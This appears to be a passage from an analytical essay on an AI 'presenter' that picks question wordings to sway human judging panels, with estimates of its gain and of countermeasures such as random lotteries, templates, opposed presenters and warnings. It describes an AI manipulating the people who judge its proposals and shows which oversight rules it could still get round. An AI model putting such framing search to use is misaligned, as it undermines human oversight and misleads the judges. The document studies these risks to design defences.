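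Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, prove a related result. In the classical theorem, each additional juror in effect brings a new, independent clue about what happened, but jurors in a courtroom all see the same evidence. If we know that a defendant is guilty and the first ten jurors have voted to acquit, we should suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh to acquit too. Dietrich and List define an ideal vote as the best possible interpretation of the evidence, and assume that each juror is more likely than not to match it. As the jury grows, its chance of being right then approaches the chance that the evidence is not misleading. If the evidence would mislead an ideal observer in one case in ten, a very large jury is right about 90% of the time.

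The shared evidence includes the testimony and whether the defendant looks relaxed or stressed in court. The presentation of a question plays the same role in the model, since every judge receives it. But a framing effect can do more damage than a misleading clue. If the wording leads most judges away from the ideal interpretation of the evidence, each judge is more likely than not to misread it, and enlarging the jury makes the wrong answer more certain.

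The encyclopedia entry suggests a weaker assumption, that judges can be incompetent on some problems as long as they are competent at least as often and by as much. This is reasonable only if nobody chooses the circumstances in which people judge, but a presenter chooses those circumstances.

### Who changes their answer

The calculation for 101 judges assumes that each has the same probability of saying yes, but an experiment measures only the share of a group that says yes. A rise from 45% to 55% might mean that every judge became 10 points more likely to say yes. It might also mean that a tenth of the judges were undecided and all of them switched, while everyone else would have given the same answer either way. *Binary Outcomes* illustrates this with women in paid work. One may be about to leave her job and another may be certain to stay, but the data record both as employed.

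The distinction makes no difference for a panel drawn at random from the population, and the majority table applies in both cases. It matters for a single judge, because if she has a firm opinion, the presentation has no effect and the 10 points only describe our uncertainty about what kind of person she is. On a fixed panel of 101 with 45 members in favour, the presenter needs six more votes. The result then depends on how close the six most persuadable opponents are to changing their minds, which the average shift does not measure.

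Firm opinions also limit the combined effect of frames. Suppose 40% of people always say yes, 40% always say no, and the remaining 20% are evenly divided. A frame with a 3-point gap in the whole population must then have a 15-point gap among the undecided, or 0.6 in log-odds. Ten such frames raise the share saying yes to 59%, and no number of frames can raise it above 60%. The simple threshold model predicts 65% for ten frames and 77% for twenty. For five frames, it predicts 57%, compared with 56% when opinions are firm, so an experiment with only a few frames could hardly distinguish the two models.

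There is some evidence of such a mixture. Hewitt and colleagues found somewhat larger average effects among political independents than among partisans. In *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading*, Kalla and Broockman conclude from 49 field experiments that campaign contact almost never persuades meaningful numbers of voters when a Republican faces a Democrat in a general election. Even so, a limit of 60% gives little protection under majority rule, because the presenter is certain to fail only if more than half the judges are firmly against it.

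Economists use a *persuasion rate* to measure how many people a message moves. DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2010), in *Persuasion*, define it as the percentage of people who change their behaviour, out of those who receive the message and are not already persuaded. If a frame raises the share of yes verdicts from 45% to 55%, it could only have persuaded the 55% who would have said no, so the rate is 10/55, or 18%. A rise from 85% to 95% is also 10 points, but the rate is 10/15, or 67%.

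*Identifying the effect of persuasion* (2023) shows that the usual formula does not, in general, give the rate for any actual group of people. In that literature, people choose what to watch, a complication that doesn't arise when every judge has to read the question. But some judges may still move away from the verdict the presenter wants. If 15% switch to yes and 5% switch to no, the share of yes verdicts rises by 10 points, while 27% of the persuadable judges were persuaded, not the 18% the formula gives.

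Jun and Lee (2024), in *Learning the Effect of Persuasion via Difference-In-Differences*, distinguish a forward rate of persuasion from a backward one. The forward rate is the share persuaded among people who would otherwise have said no. The backward rate is the share of people saying yes who would not have done so without the message. For the twenty frames, the two rates can be very different, assuming the frames switch no one from yes to no. When the share saying yes rises from 10% to 27%, the forward rate is only 19%, but the backward rate is 63%. When it rises from 50% to 77%, the forward rate is 54% and the backward rate is 35%. The presenter therefore persuades a larger share of the people who would have said no on the evenly divided question, while framing accounts for a larger share of the yes answers on the unpopular one.

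### When each verdict sets the next question

When an AI consults people regularly, its later questions will often depend on earlier answers. A committee that approves a pilot project, for example, will next have to decide whether to expand it. If a plan needs ten approvals in a row and each neutral verdict is 45%, ten separate panels of 101 judges would approve everything about once in a hundred million attempts. If the presenter raises each verdict to 55%, the plan passes 18% of the time with panels of 101 and 99% of the time with panels of 1,001.

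Larger panels do protect against a presenter who asks the same question repeatedly. If each judge has a 45% chance of saying yes, a presenter who submits a proposal to ten separate panels of 101 wins a majority on at least one of them 82% of the time. With panels of 1,001, that falls below 1%. Repetition relies on random error, which large panels average out, but they don't remove the shift that a favourable presentation causes in all the judges.

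Sometimes each verdict moves a policy one step further, such as another increase in a budget. How far the presenter can move it depends on what the judges compare each proposal with. Suppose they have a fixed idea of the right budget. Under neutral wording, half of them support an increase when the budget is at that level, and the log-odds of support fall by 0.2 for every step above it. Starting from that level, a presenter who can shift the log-odds by 1.2 can win six increases, after which the opposition exactly offsets the framing. With the middle assumptions, the presenter can win only one. But if judges come to regard each new budget as normal, their opposition never builds up. Even a shift of 0.15 then wins a large panel's approval every time, so the total increase depends on how many times the presenter asks.

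Real judges are probably somewhere in between, but we can't tell where from experiments in which each person answers only one question. People who see the same presenter many times may learn to discount its wording, which would make the shift smaller over time.

A weak presenter can also gain from a sequence that contains only a few close questions. Suppose the neutral verdicts of twenty questions are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, and large panels decide. With the middle assumptions, the presenter can choose the answer to about one question in thirteen, but there is a 79% chance that at least one of the twenty is close enough to decide this way. If that question determines which questions follow, the presenter has also influenced verdicts that no wording could have changed directly. The even spread is an arbitrary assumption, and committees may face closer questions, since people rarely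 put obvious decisions to a vote.

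## Rules that reduce the presenter's gain

Whoever organises the judging can limit how many presentations the presenter tries, restrict what it may vary, or stop it from choosing the text. Some of these rules remove much less of the gain than they seem to.

### Limiting the search

A presenter limited to ten candidates still gains 1.54σ on average by choosing the best one, nearly half of the 3.24σ gained by choosing from a thousand. With σ = 1.5, the gain is 2.3 points instead of 4.9.

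The limit may also fail to reduce the presenter's gain. A presenter with 10,000 people for its trials does best by testing about twelve candidates anyway. A presenter that has already learned which version of each feature works best needs to submit only one text. To enforce the limit, the organiser would have to control what the presenter writes and tests in private, which is hard if the presenter is an AI that can draft and discard a thousand texts in a few minutes.

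A ban on trials lowers the prediction accuracy ρ instead. For the presenter that ranks a million texts with a simulator and tests the top fifty on people, the ban would cut the gain from 5.1 points to 3.3.

Requiring a fixed template for every question is more effective, because it stops the presenter from varying some features at all. If effects add, the gain is proportional to K, the number of features the presenter can still vary, so fixing ten of the twenty 3-point frames halves the gain from 30 points to 15. On the log-odds scale, the highest verdict the presenter can reach from 50% falls from 77% to 65%. The template also reduces the number of possible texts from a million to about a thousand. That reduction would lower the gain by only a third if the verdicts on different texts were independent and had the same spread.

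A template reduces the presenter's gain less when frames overlap, because the frames it leaves free can produce most of the same effect as the ones it fixes. With the weak negative interactions described earlier, the best combination of twenty frames gains about 12 points. If a template fixes ten of the frames, half of them in the favourable version, the presenter can still gain about 11 points.

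### Drawing presentations at random

If a lottery picks the presentation from a pool that the presenter did not choose, the expected shift is zero, however good the presenter is at searching. A single draw is still typically off by σ. Averaging the verdicts under n independent presentations reduces this error to σ/√n.

The organiser can get most of this benefit by drawing a separate presentation for each judge. In the earlier case, with an average verdict of 45% and a σ of 5 points, even the largest panels vote yes about 16% of the time if all the judges see the same text. When each judge sees a separately drawn text, the effects of the texts average out along with the other differences between judges, and a panel of 1,001 votes yes less than 0.1% of the time.

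The presentations have to be independent. If they are rewordings of one draft and their effects have a correlation of 0.5, the error never falls below 0.71σ, however many the organiser uses.

Who writes the pool of presentations matters even more. Suppose the rule requires an average over n presentations, but the presenter supplies them and picks the n most favourable of a thousand. The table compares this with an honest lottery for σ = 1.5.

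| Presentations averaged | Typical error with a lottery (points) | Gain if the presenter picks them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.47 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.15 | 2.6 |

Averaging over ten presentations removes less than a fifth of the gain if the presenter wrote all ten. Picking one of those ten at random removes no more, because each one already favors the presenter's side. If the presenter writes ten texts and someone independent writes another ten, the gain falls by half, to 2 points.

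If the organiser asks a language model to write the pool, the result may be less varied than it looks. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) passed texts through chains of 100 calls to Gemini 3.0 Flash, where each call had to pass the important parts of the text to the next. Texts that began with different degrees of certainty, emotion and balance all drifted towards the same moderate, analytical style. When a text contained several viewpoints, strong arguments survived but weaker, valid ones disappeared. Human readers rated the final texts as more credible and polished than the originals, although they remembered fewer facts and saw less balance.

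Someone writing a pool would not rewrite each text a hundred times, but most of the details lost from a news article disappeared within the first 20 steps. Only about nine of its 26 details remained at the end. If every text in a pool leaves out the same consideration, the verdicts will agree closely and averaging them won't reveal the omission.

### Two opposed presenters

The organiser can let a second presenter argue for the opposite answer instead of restricting the first. Suppose each judge reads one text from each side, the two shifts add, and both sides search a thousand candidates with equal accuracy. Their gains then cancel on average, though luck still leaves a typical error of about 0.75 points when σ is 1.5.

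If one side searches a million candidates and the other a thousand, the first keeps an advantage of 4.86σ − 3.24σ, or about 1.6σ, which is 2.4 points when σ is 1.5. Both figures halve if judges in effect average the two texts. Unequal accuracy can give one side almost as large an advantage as unequal search. When both sides search a thousand candidates, but one predicts effects with ρ = 0.9 and the other with ρ = 0.45, the better predictor keeps an advantage of about 1.5σ.

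A human opponent may therefore not be enough against an AI, since the AI that Hackenburg and colleagues tested beat even elite debaters. Its lead depended on writing more and faster, so giving both sides the same short word limit might narrow it.

Opposing presenters that search equally can also fail to cancel each other out if one answer is easier to promote. In the earlier example, mentioning all five considerations that favour yes gains 1 point for yes, while leaving them all out gains 14 for no. Adding these shifts predicts a net loss of 13 points for yes, but a judge who reads both texts finds the five considerations in the yes text, so leaving them out of the other achieves nothing. An opposing presenter should help much more against a presenter that hides things than against one that words them more strikingly.

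### Experiments with competing frames

The political scientists Paul Sniderman and Sean Theriault (2004) tested what happens when people hear both sides in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*. They asked Americans about issues such as whether an extremist group should be free to hold a rally. Some people heard the question with a reference to free speech, some with a reference to the risk of violence, and some with both. Either reference alone moved opinion in the expected direction, but people who heard both tended to choose the side that matched their own values.

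An opposed presenter would solve most of the problem if that always happened, but Sniderman and Theriault used frames of roughly similar strength. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, Dennis Chong and James Druckman varied the frames' strength. They first had people rate how effective the frames were, then showed different combinations to other participants. On a proposal to limit urban growth, for example, protecting open space was a strong argument in favour and economic cost was a strong argument against.

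Two opposed frames of similar strength roughly cancelled. When people saw a strong frame and an opposing weak one, the strong one had more influence, and the weak one sometimes backfired, pushing people further towards the strong frame's side. So the side with the better frame keeps an advantage, as the subtraction above predicts, and a backfire makes it larger than predicted. The presenter that searches harder will usually have the stronger frame.

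When Chong and Druckman separated the competing messages by days or weeks in a later study (2010), most people gave more weight to the one they had heard last. An organiser who wants the two sides to cancel each other out should therefore present them together.

Amsalem and Zoizner found only small effects when frames compete, which is encouraging, especially because they consider those experiments more realistic than the rest. But researchers picked the frames by hand, and nobody seems to have tested the best of a thousand frames for one side against the best of ten for the other.

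### Putting the same question several ways

An organiser can also ask a question in several ways and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign that the verdict is unsettled. Under one strict version, a proposal passes only if it wins a majority under each of ten randomly drawn presentations. The least favourable of the ten is on average 1.54σ below the mean, so with large panels the proposal needs average support of about 52.3% if σ is 1.5 points, and about 65% if σ is 10 points. The rule is therefore stricter for questions on which wording matters more.

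This rule favours whatever happens when a proposal fails. A presenter that wants proposals rejected could block many of them if it could contribute even one of the ten texts. Sending unsettled questions back for more discussion or evidence would be fairer than counting them as rejected.

The same comparison can check a presenter after the fact. Suppose the presenter submits the best of a thousand texts, which gains 4.9 points when σ is 1.5. The organiser gives that text to one group of judges and randomly drawn texts to another. With about 830 judges per group, the expected gap is twice its standard error. The organiser could use smaller panels by combining results from many questions, if they know which answer the presenter wanted each time.

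Asking the same judges twice, with different wording each time, reveals more than comparing groups because it shows how many individuals switch. Some people change their answers even when the wording stays the same, so the organiser also needs a control group that gets the same wording both times.

Judges who see two versions of a question may recognise it and repeat their first answer. Robyn LeBoeuf and Eldar Shafir (2003), in *Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames*, compared people who enjoy thinking hard with people who don't. Those who enjoy it gave more consistent answers when they saw both versions of a problem, but when each person saw only one version, the framing swayed both groups equally. Consistent answers from the same judge are therefore weak evidence that the first presentation had no effect on her. The organiser should at least randomise which version comes first, and compare the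 first answers of judges who started with different versions.

### Warnings, discussion and expertise

Warning the judges is easier than any of these measures. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested two warnings on 1,500 British adults, who chatted with a bot that argued for one of 60 policies. The bot moved opinion by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale without a warning, and by 13.1 points with one of the warnings, a prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI, so they learned almost nothing from the label.

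A third group also saw the bot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and an order to hide its aim. Seeing these instructions cut the effect to 6.3 points. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) also supports preparing people in advance.

If a warning halves every presentation's shift, it halves σ, and a presenter that searches a thousand texts gains no more than it would from about twelve without the warning. But the experiment measured only the average effect of one persuasive strategy. A warning that takes 6 points off every text would give the same result and leave σ and the gain from selection unchanged. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also point out that people may get used to the warning, and that it depends on what the bot's operator reports. An organiser who doesn't know an AI's goal therefore can't warn the judges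 about it.

Discussion among judges can reduce the presenter's gain if the judges have seen different presentations. Druckman (2004), in *Political Preference Formation*, gave people classic framing problems and let some of them discuss the problems in groups. Framing effects shrank greatly, and often disappeared, in groups whose members had received different versions, but were more persistent in groups where everyone had received the same version. A panel that reads one text from one presenter is like the groups that received a single version. This could be changed by drawing a separate presentation for each judge before they meet.

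Druckman found experts less susceptible to framing, but Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) found physicians affected about as much as patients. They asked patients, physicians and students to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. About 18% chose radiation when shown survival rates, and 44% when shown death rates.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2015) gave professional philosophers moral dilemmas and a version of the disease problem. The philosophers were as susceptible to framing and order as other academics were. They were no less susceptible when they had to pause and were encouraged to consider other ways of describing the case, or when they claimed expertise on the issue. AI researchers who recruit experts to judge unfamiliar moral questions may therefore get little protection from these effects, even if they tell the experts to think carefully.

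### Whether any presentation is neutral

A critic could object that all these rules aim for a neutral presentation, which doesn't exist. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein argue in *Nudge* (2008) that people who organise choices can't avoid influencing them. A cafeteria has to put some food first, and a question has to be worded in some way.

Some wordings also help people reason better than others. Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer (1998) gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems, such as estimating the chance that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. The physicians reasoned correctly about 10% of the time when the problems used probabilities and 46% of the time when they used counts of patients ("8 of every 10 women with breast cancer test positive"). Picking each judge's format at random would give about half of the judges the more confusing one.

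Logically equivalent wordings can still convey different information. Craig McKenzie and Jonathan Nelson (2003) found that people are more likely to call a glass half empty if it used to be full, and that listeners who hear the phrase infer that it was. In such cases, a listener who responds to the wording is using real evidence about what the speaker knows.

That last argument fails for a presenter that searches. The phrase is informative only because ordinary speakers choose it for reasons connected with the glass. A presenter that searches instead picks whichever phrase gets more yes votes, so listeners who keep drawing the usual conclusion will be misled.

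No wording is neutral, but the rules don't need a neutral one. A lottery makes the expected verdict independent of what the presenter wants, even if every text in the pool is somewhat biased. In Armstrong and colleagues' terms, the presenter can no longer rig the process. The pool may still be biased, and its author is responsible for that, but the bias won't grow when the presenter gets better at searching.

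It is harder to allow for better explanations. The organiser could test how well people understand the facts after reading each text, discard the texts that do badly, and draw at random from the rest. Without the random draw, the presenter would keep most of its gain. If one text in twenty passes the test, and understanding is unrelated to which answer a text favours, a presenter that starts with a million texts can still choose from 50,000, and its gain falls only from 4.86σ to about 4.24σ.

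This still loses something when the presenter knows more than anyone else and is trying to help. The warning in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment made a bot less persuasive even though it argued mainly with facts and evidence, and some of what it said was presumably true and useful. Letting the presenter explain freely and giving an opponent the same space would lose less, but only if the opponent is able to answer well.

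A comprehension test can't settle which values a question should emphasise, because two texts may convey the same facts equally well while one dwells on freedom and the other on safety. Irving and Askell would presumably ask which emphasis the judges would endorse after long reflection, but nobody can run that test before the vote. If Armstrong is right that such questions often have no true answer, the lottery shifts influence from the presenter to whoever writes the texts in the pool. If the opposing sides each wrote an equal share, they would split that influence.
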